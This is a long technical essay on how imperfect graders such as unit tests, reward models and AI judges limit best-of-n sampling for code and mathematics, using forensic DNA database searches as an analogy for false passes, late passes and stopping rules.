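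The ceiling hardly matters when n is small. With 10 candidates, a grader that accepted 90% of correct programs and no wrong ones would succeed 8.6% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the real tests. With 100 candidates, the rates are 60% and 41%. Iyengar proves that the gap between the two rates can never exceed nf. So nf limits how much false passes can lower the procedure's success rate, although it is a poor guide to whether one accepted candidate is correct.

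For a given b, the ceiling depends only on the ratio t/f. Mukherjee and colleagues write the shortfall from perfect accuracy in terms of the difference t − f, known as Youden's index. Their formula is correct and agrees with Iyengar's, but it also contains s, which depends on t and f. A developer who picked the grader with the larger difference could therefore choose the one with the lower ceiling. Suppose stricter tests accept only 45% of correct programs but just 0.1% of wrong ones. The difference t − f falls from 0.89 to about 0.45, while the precision rises from 48% to 82%. With 100 candidates, the stricter tests succeed 35% of the time instead of 41%, because they reject so many correct programs. With 500 candidates, they succeed 77% of the time, while the original tests have reached their ceiling of 48%.

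### Where the ceiling was first measured

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan described the ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), two years before Iyengar's formula. They pointed out that a weak model can never match a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if its accepted attempts are correct less often than the strong model's first attempt. Some researchers at the time hoped that repeated attempts would be enough.

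They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the grader and much larger test suites to determine which programs were really correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also cut off the decimal part of each number, but it passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers.

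The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs turned out to be wrong. Several models had a precision below the share of tasks that GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved at the first attempt. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. These models are now old, and better tests would raise the ceilings, but the argument itself is arithmetic and applies to any generator and any grader that sometimes accepts wrong answers. (What Stroebl and colleagues call the false positive rate is often the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That is 1 minus the precision, and not f.)

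Their figures for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, show how much the ceiling varies between tasks. They divide the HumanEval tasks into an easier 58%, where the model is right 87% of the time, and a harder 42%, where it is right 13% of the time. In their simplified model of the tests, t is 100% and f is 25% for both groups. An accepted program is then correct 96% of the time on the easier tasks and 37% of the time on the harder ones. The ceiling for the whole set is the average over tasks, about 72%, so a model that is right more than 72% of the time on its first attempt needs no grader to beat this one. Using the average b of 56% in the precision formula gives a ceiling of 84%, which is too high.

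Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the exception. If f is zero, every accepted candidate is correct, and success can approach 100% as n grows. They also regard false rejections as a lesser problem, because one can keep drawing until a correct candidate passes. That holds for a proof checker, but if f is above zero, false rejections also lower the ceiling, because they remove correct candidates while the same wrong ones still pass. If the tests in the running example accepted 45% of correct programs and still accepted 1% of wrong ones, precision would fall from 48% to 31%.

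AI judges can have a much lower ratio of t to f than the tests in the example. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A judge chosen at random accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. With those averages, t/f is about 1.8, so a pass less than doubles the odds that an answer is correct. If such a judge replaced the tests in the running example, an accepted program would have less than a 2% chance of being correct.

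Majority voting also has a ceiling, although it does not accept or reject answers. With many samples, the vote settles on the answer the generator gives most often, so it succeeds only on problems where that answer is right. On MATH, the vote reaches about 43% while coverage reaches 98%, because on most of the problems the vote gets wrong, the model produced the correct answer at least once but gave some wrong answer more often.

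Whether a pass is worth acting on also depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a correct submission gains 1 and a wrong one loses c, submitting produces an average gain only when the precision is above c/(1 + c). At a precision of 48%, the loss from a wrong program must be less than about 0.9 times the gain from a correct one. For a single task with known rates, drawing more candidates can't turn an average loss into a gain, because it only makes a submission more likely. In security-sensitive code, where a bug may do several times more harm than a working program does good, submitting a program because it passed tests with 48% precision would be worse than submitting nothing.

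### Why rejecting the other candidates does not help

In a DNA database search, the people who do not match slightly strengthen the case against the suspect, but the 99 rejected programs do not strengthen the case for the one that passed.

The bonus that Balding and Donnelly calculate arises because the rest of the database is more likely to contain no match if the suspect is the source than if he is not. If the candidate programs are independent, the other 99 all fail with probability (1 − s)⁹⁹ whether or not this one is correct, so the bonus is a factor of exactly 1.

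Only one person can be the source of the crime sample, so excluding someone eliminates a rival to the person who matches. Rejecting a program has no such effect on the other candidates, because any number of programs can be correct.

Suppose somebody had put exactly one correct program into a pool of 100, and the same tests accepted exactly one program. The odds that the accepted program is the correct one would be t(1 − f) to 99(1 − t)f, or 9 to 1, which is a 90% chance instead of 48%. The 99 rejections are the same as before, but they matter in this case because the accepted program can be wrong only if the tests also rejected the correct one.

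Something like the bonus returns when a question has one right answer and the candidates give only a few different answers. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. A small model answers a problem four times, and the system groups the attempts by final answer. If the answers differ, the system gives a second model, the checker, one solution for each distinct answer. It also tells the checker that at most one answer can be right and that all of them may be wrong.

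Suppose there are three distinct answers, each with a 20% chance of being right, and a 40% chance that none is. The checker accepts a right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and its errors on different answers are independent. If it accepts the first answer before checking the other two, the chance that the first is right is 53%. If it then rejects the other two, the chance rises to 67%. Even ruling them out with certainty would raise it only to 69%, because the right answer may be missing from the list. In a multiple-choice question the list is complete, so ruling out every other option would prove the first one right. The same is true when the police test a ship's whole crew and the culprit must be one of them.

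The number of distinct answers matters here, not the number of samples. If 60 samples give the same wrong answer, rejecting it removes only one possibility. Repeated answers also make the success formula less reliable, because a checker that accepts a wrong answer once will probably accept it again when another sample repeats it. Iyengar notes that the formula does not model such duplicates and may therefore be biased, especially when n is large.

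When the list of answers is short, the prior odds for each answer can come from its number of votes. Agrawal and colleagues use this to decide when a checker should overrule the majority. Suppose answers with three of the four votes are right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). The checker should then prefer the one-vote answer only if the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio above 12.

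In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, a checker stronger than the model that wrote the answers met this kind of standard and improved on majority voting by 3.5 to 5.9 percentage points on three sets of problems. When the original model checked its own answers under the same instructions, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points. It judged its own solutions sound roughly ten times as often as the stronger checker did, so its approval carried little information. The stronger checker did even better when it could reason freely, so the gain did not come from the elaborate checklist the researchers had designed for it.

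## Measuring how often the grader passes wrong answers

The calculations so far assumed that f, the chance that the grader accepts a wrong candidate, is known. When correct candidates are rare, precision depends heavily on f. For the generator that is right once in 100 attempts, lowering f from 1% to 1 in 10,000 would raise the precision from 48% to 99%. Forensic scientists have spent decades working out how to estimate the match probability p, which plays the same role in DNA searches. Much of their trouble came from using a single value of p when it varies from case to case.

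### Relatives, shared ancestry and laboratory error

Weir (2007), in *The rarity of DNA profiles*, calculated how often two people would match at all 13 loci that US laboratories then used:

| Relationship | Chance of a match at 13 loci |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 in 50 trillion |
| First cousins | 1 in 500 billion |
| Parent and child | 1 in 170 million |
| Full siblings | 1 in 200,000 |

The figure for unrelated people already allows for shared ancestry. Members of the same population have distant ancestors in common, so they share more variants than people drawn from the whole world would. Weir used a cautious value for this effect, which raised the estimated probability of a match between unrelated people about tenfold. The probability for siblings is another 250 million times higher.

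One untested brother can create more doubt than everyone else combined. Balding gives an example with a defendant whose DNA matches, his brother and 100 unrelated men, all equally likely before the test to be the source. The brother would match with probability 1 in 100, and each unrelated man with probability 1 in a million. The chance that the defendant is not the source is then about 1%. An expert who forgot the brother would put it at only 0.01%.

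Laboratory error can make p almost irrelevant. If the chance of a false match through error is 1 in 100,000, the likelihood ratio of a match is about 100,000 whether p is 1 in a billion or 1 in a trillion. Balding points out that only errors that could have produced the reported match count. Contamination of the crime sample with the suspect's DNA could produce a false match, but many other mistakes would produce a non-match. This makes the relevant rate hard to find, and even good blind trials of a laboratory differ from the case in court. Forensic science has been slower than other fields to publish its error rates, according to *Error rates in forensic DNA analysis* (2014).

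A grader's false passes have analogous causes. A program that is right except in one unusual case is like a sibling of the source, because it gives the expected output on nearly every test. A program written for some other task is like an unrelated person and will almost never pass. Faults in the software that runs the tests, such as recording a crash as a pass, correspond to laboratory error. A developer who measured f on programs written for other tasks would get a reassuringly low value but learn little about how often the grader passes the mistakes the generator actually makes.

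### The Arizona search

In 2001, analysts in Arizona reported that two apparently unrelated people in the state's offender database matched at nine of 13 loci. Bicka Barlow, a public defender in San Francisco, later asked an Arizona court for a full count, arguing that the official statistics could be "wrong by orders of magnitude". The court ordered the search in 2005. Mueller (2008), in *Can simple population genetic models reconcile partial match frequencies*, reports that among 65,493 profiles, 122 pairs matched at nine loci, 20 at ten, one at eleven and one at twelve.

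Two unrelated people match at nine given loci with a probability of roughly 1 in 17 billion, so 122 such pairs among 65,493 people looks like proof that the theory is wrong. Brenner (2007), in *Arizona DNA Database Matches*, shows why it is not:

1. The search compared every profile with every other, which makes 65,493 × 65,492 / 2, or about 2.14 billion pairs.
2. A pair could match at any nine of the 13 loci, and there are 715 ways to choose nine. That gives about 1.5 trillion opportunities for a nine-locus match.
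3. Two unrelated people match at an average locus about 1 time in 13.66. They match at nine particular loci and differ at the other four about 1 time in 22 billion.

Dividing 1.5 trillion by 22 billion gives an expected 68 pairs. Similarly, 23 people form 253 pairs, so there is a better than even chance that two of them share a birthday. The mathematician Keith Devlin wrote that the Arizona matches appeared to contradict the theory. Brenner replied that Devlin had confused the number of people with the number of pairs.

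A police search makes far fewer comparisons. If a degraded crime sample gave results at only nine loci, a search of the same database would compare it with 65,493 profiles. The chance of any coincidental match with an unrelated person would be about 1 in 250,000, even though the same p predicts dozens of matches when every profile in the database is compared with every other.

Arizona still had more matches than Brenner's calculation predicts, and the excess grows with the number of loci. The search found 1.8 times the expected number of nine-locus pairs and nine times the expected number of ten-locus pairs. It also found a twelve-locus pair, which the calculation predicts in only one such database in 1,600. Siblings would produce this pattern, because they are much more likely than other people to match at many loci. The eleven- and twelve-locus pairs were siblings, according to a conference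 abstract from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (2014).

Mueller tested this explanation by simulating databases with Arizona's ethnic mix. Without relatives or shared ancestry, the simulated databases contained about 100 nine-locus pairs and four ten-locus pairs. Adding only siblings, or only shared ancestry, produced too many nine-locus pairs before it produced enough ten-locus pairs. Siblings and shared ancestry together could account for both counts if the database held roughly 1,000 to 3,000 pairs of siblings. Adding parents and children made little difference.

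Even Mueller's best models would give a result as extreme as Arizona's only 9 to 12% of the time. He wanted to check them against other databases, which officials had mostly refused to release. But the count rules out the largest errors that Barlow suggested, at least for nine loci. If the true chance of a match between unrelated people were 100 times higher than the theoretical one, the search should have found nearly 7,000 nine-locus pairs.

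### Errors per comparison and errors per search

The many comparisons in the Arizona search were obvious, but in other forensic work they are easier to miss. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) describes an examiner who wants to know whether a particular tool cut a wire found at a crime scene. The examiner cuts a metal sheet with the tool, then slides the wire along the cut under a microscope to find where the scratches line up best. The examiner reports one conclusion, but each position along the cut is another chance to find a coincidental resemblance.

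In their example, the blade is 15 mm long and the wire 2 mm wide. About 7.5 widths of wire fit along the cut, and the blade leaves marks on two edges, which makes at least 15 separate comparisons. A computer that shifts the wire one pixel at a time makes about 40,000 comparisons, but these are far from independent because neighbouring positions overlap heavily.

If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match follows the same formula as for at least one pass in a pool of wrong candidates, with the error rate per comparison in place of f. Vanderplas and colleagues found no error studies of cut wires, so they used error rates from studies of marks on bullets and cartridge cases. Those rates averaged 2%, which gives a 26% chance of at least one false match in 15 comparisons. The lowest rate, 0.45%, gives a chance of about 7%. Both figures are rough because nobody knows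 how well these rates apply to wires.

A grader may also combine several comparisons into one verdict. Suppose an AI judge checks an answer against five sample solutions and accepts it if it seems to agree with any of them. If each check wrongly finds agreement 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the judge accepts a wrong answer 4.9% of the time. A test system that reruns a failing program several times and accepts any success has the same problem. The developer should therefore measure f on the grader's final verdict, after all the checks and reruns, before working out what happens with n candidates.

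The error rate also depends on whether the total includes inconclusive decisions. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, criticises a study in which handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different people and wrongly attributed them to the same person 114 times. The study reported an error rate of 3.1%, which rises to 3.6% when inconclusive decisions are left out, as Kukucka recommends.

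Whether to count a grader's undecided results, such as tests that run out of time, depends on what the system does with them. If the system discards the candidate, f is the number of false passes divided by the number of wrong candidates, including undecided ones. If it repeats the test until it gets a verdict, the denominator should exclude undecided results.

### Why an average misleads

Forensic scientists never know p exactly, and using the average of its possible values understates the chance that another person shares the culprit's trait. Suppose that either 0.5% or 1.5% of people have some trait, and the two possibilities are equally likely, so the average is 1%. Then a crime occurs, and the culprit has the trait. The culprit is three times as likely to have it if the figure is 1.5%, so the odds are now 3 to 1 that 1.5% is right. The chance that another person has the trait is therefore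 three quarters of 1.5% plus one quarter of 0.5%, or 1.25%.

In general, if p is the average and σ² is the variance, a measure of how widely the possible values spread around it, the correct match probability is

p + σ²/p

Slooten and Meester derive this by weighting each possible value in proportion to its size, because a culprit with the trait is more likely to be found where the trait is common. The weighted average is (p² + σ²)/p, which equals p + σ²/p. In the example, σ is 0.5%, so σ²/p is 0.25%. On Balding's island of 101 people, adding this to p lowers the chance that a matching suspect is guilty from 50% to 44%. Using the plain average is therefore unfair to the suspect. Balding warns that σ²/p is often much larger than p for real DNA profiles.

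The same formula applies to a grader whose false-pass rate varies between tasks, although none of these authors makes the connection. Let f be the mean of that rate across tasks and σ² its variance. If one wrong answer to a task passes, the chance that another wrong answer to the same task will pass is f + σ²/f.

In the most extreme case, the grader accepts every wrong answer on 1% of tasks and none on the rest. The average f is then 1% and the variance σ² is 0.0099, so σ²/f is 99% and f + σ²/f is 100%. If one wrong answer passes, any other wrong answer to the same task is certain to pass, so a developer who assumed it had only a 1% chance would be wrong.

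The average is adequate if the system draws one candidate per task and b and t are the same on every task. In the running example, where b is 1% and t is 90%, 48% of accepted programs are correct whether f is 1% on every task or 100% on one task in 100. With more candidates, the two graders behave very differently:

| | f is 1% on every task | f is 100% on 1% of tasks and 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
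| Success with 100 candidates | 41% | 59% |
| Success with unlimited candidates | 48% | 99% |
| Chance that 100 wrong candidates produce a pass | 63% | 1% |

The second grader is much better overall, but on the bad 1% of tasks, less than 1% of the programs it accepts are correct, and drawing more candidates does not help. A developer who knew only the average f could not tell which column applied.

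Human examiners also vary in their error rates. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports a study in which 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. The estimated false-positive rate was 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, but a few examiners made most of the errors. For a defendant, the error rate of the examiner who handled the evidence matters more than the average.

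### How f changes with the generator and the task

Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch. Iyengar measured this on HumanEval, again with the original tests as the grader and longer ones as the truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by false-pass rate, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. This confirmed a 2024 finding by Stroebl and colleagues. A second set of programming tasks gave a correlation of 0.95 across ten models.

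A likely reason is that a weak model's wrong programs fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's fail only in unusual cases that short test suites leave out. Part of the rise may instead occur because the tasks that strong models still get wrong happen to have poor tests. Either way, a developer who measured f at 1.5% with the weak model and kept using that figure after switching to the strong one would underestimate f by a factor of about 20.

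Reward models are easier to correct because they give scores instead of verdicts. Iyengar compared wrong answers to mathematics problems from two versions of Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. With the same passing score for both, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. Iyengar then set a separate passing score for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With this adjustment, only nine of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving the larger model higher scores for correct and wrong answers alike. Unit tests have no passing score to adjust, so correcting them means writing better tests.

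The grader's error rates also change with the difficulty of the task. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Iyengar found that the rates at which AI judges accepted right and wrong answers were both correlated with difficulty. An AI judge of software repairs was more lenient on easy problems. When Iyengar's planning method used average error rates to decide how strict this judge should be, the system's success rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than it would have been with the best possible choice. When the method allowed the rates to vary by task, the gap was 0.3 points.

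### Testing the grader on known-wrong candidates

These findings suggest a way to measure f:

1. Collect tasks like the ones the system will face, for which a more reliable check than the grader exists. This might be a longer test suite, a published answer or an expert.
2. Draw candidates from the generator that the system will use, with the same instructions and settings, and use the reliable check to find the wrong ones.
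3. Run the grader on the wrong candidates exactly as the system will run it, and record the passes separately for each task.

The developer has to repeat the second step whenever they change or retrain the generator. The third step helps avoid a misleading average. A generator produces most of its wrong candidates on hard tasks, so a rate calculated from all the wrong candidates together mainly describes the hard tasks.

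Iyengar's method starts with a trial of this kind, typically with 8 to 64 candidates per task. For one set of competition problems, he ran 80,403 programs on the public tests, which served as the grader, and on the full tests, which he used to decide whether each program was correct. With so few candidates, a task can show no false passes even if its f is above zero, so Iyengar estimates how f is distributed across all the tasks and combines that distribution with each task's own results.

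Showing that f is very low takes a large trial. Suppose the grader is tested on m wrong candidates and rejects them all. If f were 3/m, this would happen only about 5% of the time, because (1 − 3/m)ᵐ is close to 5% when m is large. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that f is below about 3/m. With 300 candidates the limit is 1%, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one wrong candidate passes, the limit rises to about 4.7/m, and the developer needs about 47,000 candidates for the 1 in 10,000 limit.

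A good generator produces few wrong candidates, so collecting enough of them can take many draws. On tasks where it is right 87% of the time, a developer must draw about 2,300 candidates to get 300 wrong ones.

The 3/m rule assumes that every trial is independent and has the same f, which is exactly what fails when f varies by task. Suppose that the developer tests 30,000 wrong candidates and none passes. What this shows depends on how many tasks they came from:

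| Wrong candidates tested | 95% limit on f for any one of the tested tasks | 95% limit on the share of tasks where every wrong answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on each of 30,000 tasks | 95% | 0.01% |
| 100 on each of 300 tasks | 3% | 1% |
| 300 on each of 100 tasks | 1% | 3% |
| 30,000 on one task | 0.01% | 95% |

If the grader accepts every wrong answer on 1% of tasks, a trial on 100 tasks will include none of those tasks 37% of the time, no matter how many candidates the developer tests per task. The developer would then report an f below 1 in 10,000 when the true average is 1 in 100.

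The last column matters most for a new task, because the developer has no known wrong candidates from that task on which to test the grader. If a reliable check could identify them, the system could use that check instead of the grader. Even if a large trial shows that bad tasks are rare, the next task could still be one of them.

Mistakes in the reliable check also limit how low an f the trial can detect. If 30 of 30,000 candidates labelled wrong are actually correct, a grader that accepts 90% of correct candidates will pass 27 of those 30. The measured f would then be about 1 in 1,100 even if the grader never accepted a wrong answer. A person can fix this by examining each candidate that passes. The opposite mistake, labelling a wrong candidate correct, is harder to find because that candidate never enters the trial. Such candidates are probably also the ones the grader is most likely to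 accept, so the measured f will tend to be too low.

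## Interpreting a pass that comes after many failures

If a developer knows b, the share of a generator's candidates that are correct, the number of attempts doesn't affect the probability that a candidate that passes is correct. But for a new task, the developer usually knows only how b varies across tasks of that kind, so each rejected candidate is evidence that this task is hard.

Suppose a generator writes a correct program 20% of the time on half of all tasks and never on the other half, and nobody can tell the two kinds of task apart in advance. The tests accept 90% of correct programs and 1% of wrong ones. The developer draws one program at a time and stops at the first one that passes the tests.

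Before any test, the first program has a 10% chance of being correct, or odds of 1 to 9. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 90, so if the first program passes, the odds become 10 to 1 and the chance that it is correct rises to 91%.

Suppose that 19 programs fail and the 20th passes. A program fails 81.2% of the time on a solvable task and 99% of the time on an impossible one, so each failure multiplies the odds that the task is solvable by 0.82. After 19 failures, those odds have fallen from even to about 1 to 43. Before its test, the 20th program therefore has only a 0.45% chance of being correct. The pass still has a likelihood ratio of 90, but it raises that chance to only 29%. If the first pass comes on the 40th attempt, the program that passed is correct less than 1% of the time.

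The order of the results makes no difference. A developer who draws 20 programs at once and sees exactly one pass should also be 29% sure that the passing program is correct.

An average over all submissions hides this decline. If the system may draw up to 40 programs per task, 72% of the programs it submits are correct. The developer can use that figure to judge the whole system, but as an estimate of the chance that a particular program is correct, it is too low for one that passed on the first attempt and far too high for one that passed on the 40th.

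The decline is this steep because half the tasks are impossible. Suppose instead that b is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and that the tests accept every correct program. By a formula that Meir and colleagues use, the average b among tasks with j failures and no pass is 1/(j + 2). The odds that a first pass on attempt k is correct are then exactly 1/(kf). If f is 1%, the chance that the first pass is correct is 99% when it comes on the first attempt, 83% on the 20th and 71% on the 40th.

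The np rule produces the same expression, with k in place of n and f in place of p, although its result is a likelihood ratio rather than posterior odds. A discount in proportion to the size of the search is still right for someone who starts with no idea how hard the task is. For some generators the discount should be larger. Meir and colleagues measured how quickly Llama 3.1 8B runs out of solvable problems on HumanEval. Their result implies odds of roughly 0.34/(kf) after many failures, or a 63% probability that a pass on the 20th attempt is correct if f is 1%.

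### Testing suspects until one matches

Police sometimes test one suspect after another until somebody matches. Balding and Donnelly say that most investigations arguably work this way, and they show that the eventual match is slightly stronger evidence against that person than if the police had tested them first.

Balding's island example has 101 equally likely suspects and a trait that 1 person in 100 has. If investigators test the islanders in random order, each one they clear leaves fewer possible culprits.

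| First match or pass on attempt | Chance that the islander is the culprit | Chance that the program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 52% | 73% |
| 20 | 55% | 29% |
| 40 | 62% | 0.8% |

If the first match is the 101st and last islander, he is certainly the culprit. Slooten and Meester also consider a search in which nobody recorded how many people the investigators tested. The chance that the first match is the culprit is then the average of 1 divided by the number of islanders with the trait, or 63%.

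The two columns move in opposite directions because Balding and Donnelly assume, in their appendix, that the other people's non-matches are equally likely whether the source is the suspect or someone untested. This is reasonable for DNA, because whether an innocent person matches has almost nothing to do with who the source is.

The assumption fails for programs that share an unknown b. If the 20th program is correct, the task must be solvable, and 19 failures in a row had only a 1.9% chance. If it is wrong, the task is more likely to be impossible, and the 19 failures had a 47% chance. The failures therefore divide the odds that the 20th program is correct by about 24. In the earlier DNA example with 10 million possible sources, the non-matches multiplied the odds by 1.01. The effects differ because the police know that somebody left the crime sample, while the developer does not know whether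 the generator can write a correct program at all.

Failures can also be evidence that the grader is reliable on a task. With the grader that accepts every wrong answer on 1% of tasks and none on the rest, 19 failures make it almost certain that the task is not in that 1%, so a pass on the 20th attempt is almost certainly correct. Late passes are suspect when b varies a lot between tasks and f does not.

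### Human checks of late passes

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in training in *Mining or Synthesis?*. In the method they examine, a model answers each mathematics problem n times and is then trained to prefer answers that passed to answers that failed. A problem is usable only if at least one answer passed and at least one failed. Raising n therefore mostly adds problems on which the first pass comes after many failures.

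They prove that the later the first pass comes, the higher the expected chance that it is false. A longer run of failures makes low values of b more likely, and when b is low, a larger share of passes are false. The proof assumes that b is equally likely to take any value, that t is 100% and that f is the same for every problem. The same assumptions give odds of 1/(kf).

Rao and colleagues also offer a shortcut, which exaggerates the effect. It sets b to the value that best fits one pass in n attempts, which is zero when 1/n is at or below f. If f is 1%, the shortcut gives a first pass on the 100th attempt no chance of being correct, while the full calculation gives it an even chance.

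In a test of the prediction, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered each problem up to eight times. The grader compared each final answer with a reference answer. Three people with mathematics PhDs then checked 100 passing answers from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group an answer came from. Two AI judges checked 1,000 from each group.

| Share of passes judged false | One pass and one failure in the first 2 attempts | First pass on attempt 3 or 4 | First pass on attempts 5 to 8 |
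|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is very unlikely to be. The theory also fits the human figures well. Passes in the three groups came with at least one, two and four failures, so their odds of being correct should be about 1/(2f), 1/(3f) and 1/(5f). If f is 19%, the expected shares of false passes are 28%, 36% and 49%. Rao and colleagues do not make this comparison, and the close fit to three numbers may be partly luck.

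The AI judges found the same trend but judged far fewer passes false. The DeepSeek model's shares of false passes were about half the mathematicians', and the Qwen model's were about a quarter. A developer who relied on these judges to estimate f would get a figure that was much too low.

Many of these false passes were probably right answers with unsound reasoning, since the grader had already matched the final answer. They matter for training and for anyone who needs a valid derivation, but matter less for a user who wants only the number. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also had people check solutions step by step, and found such answers in every model and problem set they tested. AI models, including GPT-4o, were again poor at spotting them. These answers affected coverage more than other measures, because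 one lucky answer among n is enough to count a problem as solved.

### Whether a larger search harms training

Rao and colleagues argue that training should therefore use few attempts. Their method, PACE, draws two answers. If both fail, it shows the model one of the failed attempts and the correct final answer, then prompts it for a corrected solution. PACE keeps the correction only if the model can reach the same answer again from the reasoning alone.

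They compared PACE with ordinary training at several values of n, using the average score on five mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

Only Llama did worse with a larger n, and by just one point, even though n = 16 gave it three times as many training pairs as n = 2. Qwen3-4B improved and Qwen3-8B barely changed. When Rao and colleagues gave Llama exactly 5,000 pairs at every n, its scores stayed between 21.3 and 21.4. They describe a decline at n = 16 in that experiment, but their figures do not show one.

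In another experiment, 20% of the reference answers were replaced with "0". The model produced a matching "0" on 4.3% of the corrupted problems with two attempts and on 28.1% with 16. Repetition alone would give a result close to this, since a 4.3% chance in two attempts implies about 30% in 16. Yet after four rounds of training, the model trained with n = 16 scored 19.1, compared with 12.7 for n = 2 and 20.4 for PACE. The n = 16 search let in more false passes than the n = 2 search, but it also found many more correct answers to learn from.

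These results support using fewer attempts to save computing time, because PACE took about a fifth as long per problem as n = 16 on two of the three models and scored nearly as high or higher. They are weak evidence that a larger search harms training, because the models had at most 8 billion parameters, all the training was on mathematics, and the researchers were comparing their own method with its rivals.

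### When several candidates pass

A second pass can make a late first pass much more credible. In the worked example, if exactly one of 20 programs passes, it is correct 29% of the time. If two pass, each is correct 87% of the time, because an impossible task rarely produces two false passes when f is 1%. This calculation assumes f is the same for every task. If some tasks have poor tests, two passes may only mean that this task is one of them.

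It also matters whether the passing candidates agree. Slooten and Meester note that when several people in a database match, some of the matches must be coincidental, because the sample has only one source. Suppose there are 10 million equally likely sources, 100,000 of them in the database, and the probability p that someone who isn't the source matches is 1 in a billion. A lone match has a 99% probability of being the source, but if two people match, the probability for each is just under 50%.

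In the same way, if a question has one right answer and two contradictory answers pass, at least one pass is false. Programs contradict each other if they give different outputs for an input that allows only one. Suppose two of the 20 candidates pass and contradict each other. If wrong candidates never agree with one another, each of the two has a 22% chance of being correct, compared with 29% for a lone pass, and there is a 56% chance that both are wrong. Even 22% may be too high, because the contradiction suggests that f is above average on this task.

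A contradiction exposes a false pass even when no one knows the right answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a generator can make the same mistake repeatedly.

### When to stop and when to abstain

A limit on the number of attempts prevents the worst late passes. In the worked example, a system that submits the first program to pass gets these results:

| Most attempts allowed | Correct submission | Wrong submission | No submission |
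|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 4% | 65% |
| 10 | 42% | 7% | 51% |
| 20 | 47% | 11% | 42% |
| 40 | 48% | 19% | 33% |
| 100 | 48% | 34% | 18% |

Raising the limit from 20 attempts to 100 increases correct submissions by about one percentage point and wrong ones by 23 points. Iyengar counts a wrong submission and no submission equally as failures, so the higher limit looks harmless on that measure.

Stroebl and colleagues measured what happens when wrong submissions are penalized. They drew 200 programs for each HumanEval task, shuffled them 1,000 times, and each time submitted the first to pass within a set number of attempts. A correct program scored 1, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8, and submitting nothing scored 0. Even with no penalty for making more attempts, the best limit was often below 10. For some weak models it was zero when a wrong program lost more than a correct one gained. They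 explain that problems needing more attempts tend to be harder, and so produce more false passes.

Similarly, in the worked example, if the loss from submitting a wrong program equals the gain from submitting a correct one, the first program to pass is worth submitting only if it comes by the 15th attempt. If the loss is four times the gain, the last worthwhile attempt is the seventh, and at eight times it is the second.

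The general rule is to stop when the expected value of continuing falls below the value of abstaining. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies this rule to a model that can abandon an answer partway through. Stopping matters even more when each attempt tries to repair the last one, because a repair can break a correct answer. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) tested a stopping rule for repeated repairs on school mathematics with a small model. With the rule, the final answer was valid 60.6 percentage points more often than when the system always made five rounds of repairs.

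A developer with many tasks can also move on to other tasks after a failure. Meir and colleagues try every task once, set aside those that pass, and retry the rest in further rounds. They prove that this yields the most correct accepted solutions per attempt, however difficulty varies across tasks, if t is greater than f. On a set of school mathematics problems, a small Llama model solved 81% in the first round. With the same number of attempts, it solved 34% when it had to finish each problem before starting the next.

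If the developer does not know how b varies, a simple safeguard is to choose n so that nf is small. On an impossible task, the chance of a wrong submission is at most nf, which is 5% for five attempts when f is 1%. But nf must also be small compared with the share of tasks that the system can solve. If 1% of tasks were solvable instead of half, only 11% of submissions would be correct with five attempts.

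A single pass after many failures is best treated as a lead, which is how the 1992 committee wanted police to use a database match. The program that passes on the 20th attempt has a 29% chance of being correct, which is too low to submit it in most settings. But it is about 64 times as likely to be correct as it was before its test, so it is worth checking by other means.

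## Picking the highest score and deciding how many to draw

When a grader gives scores, best-of-n usually keeps the highest-scoring candidate, however low its score. Whether drawing more candidates gives a better winner depends on how often the very highest scores go to correct candidates, and a small trial contains few such scores.

### What a score is worth

The likelihood ratio at a score is the probability that a correct candidate gets that score, divided by the probability that a wrong one does. Multiplying it by the prior odds, b to 1 − b, gives the odds that a candidate with that score is correct. Converted to a probability, these odds are the local precision, the fraction of candidates with exactly that score that are correct.

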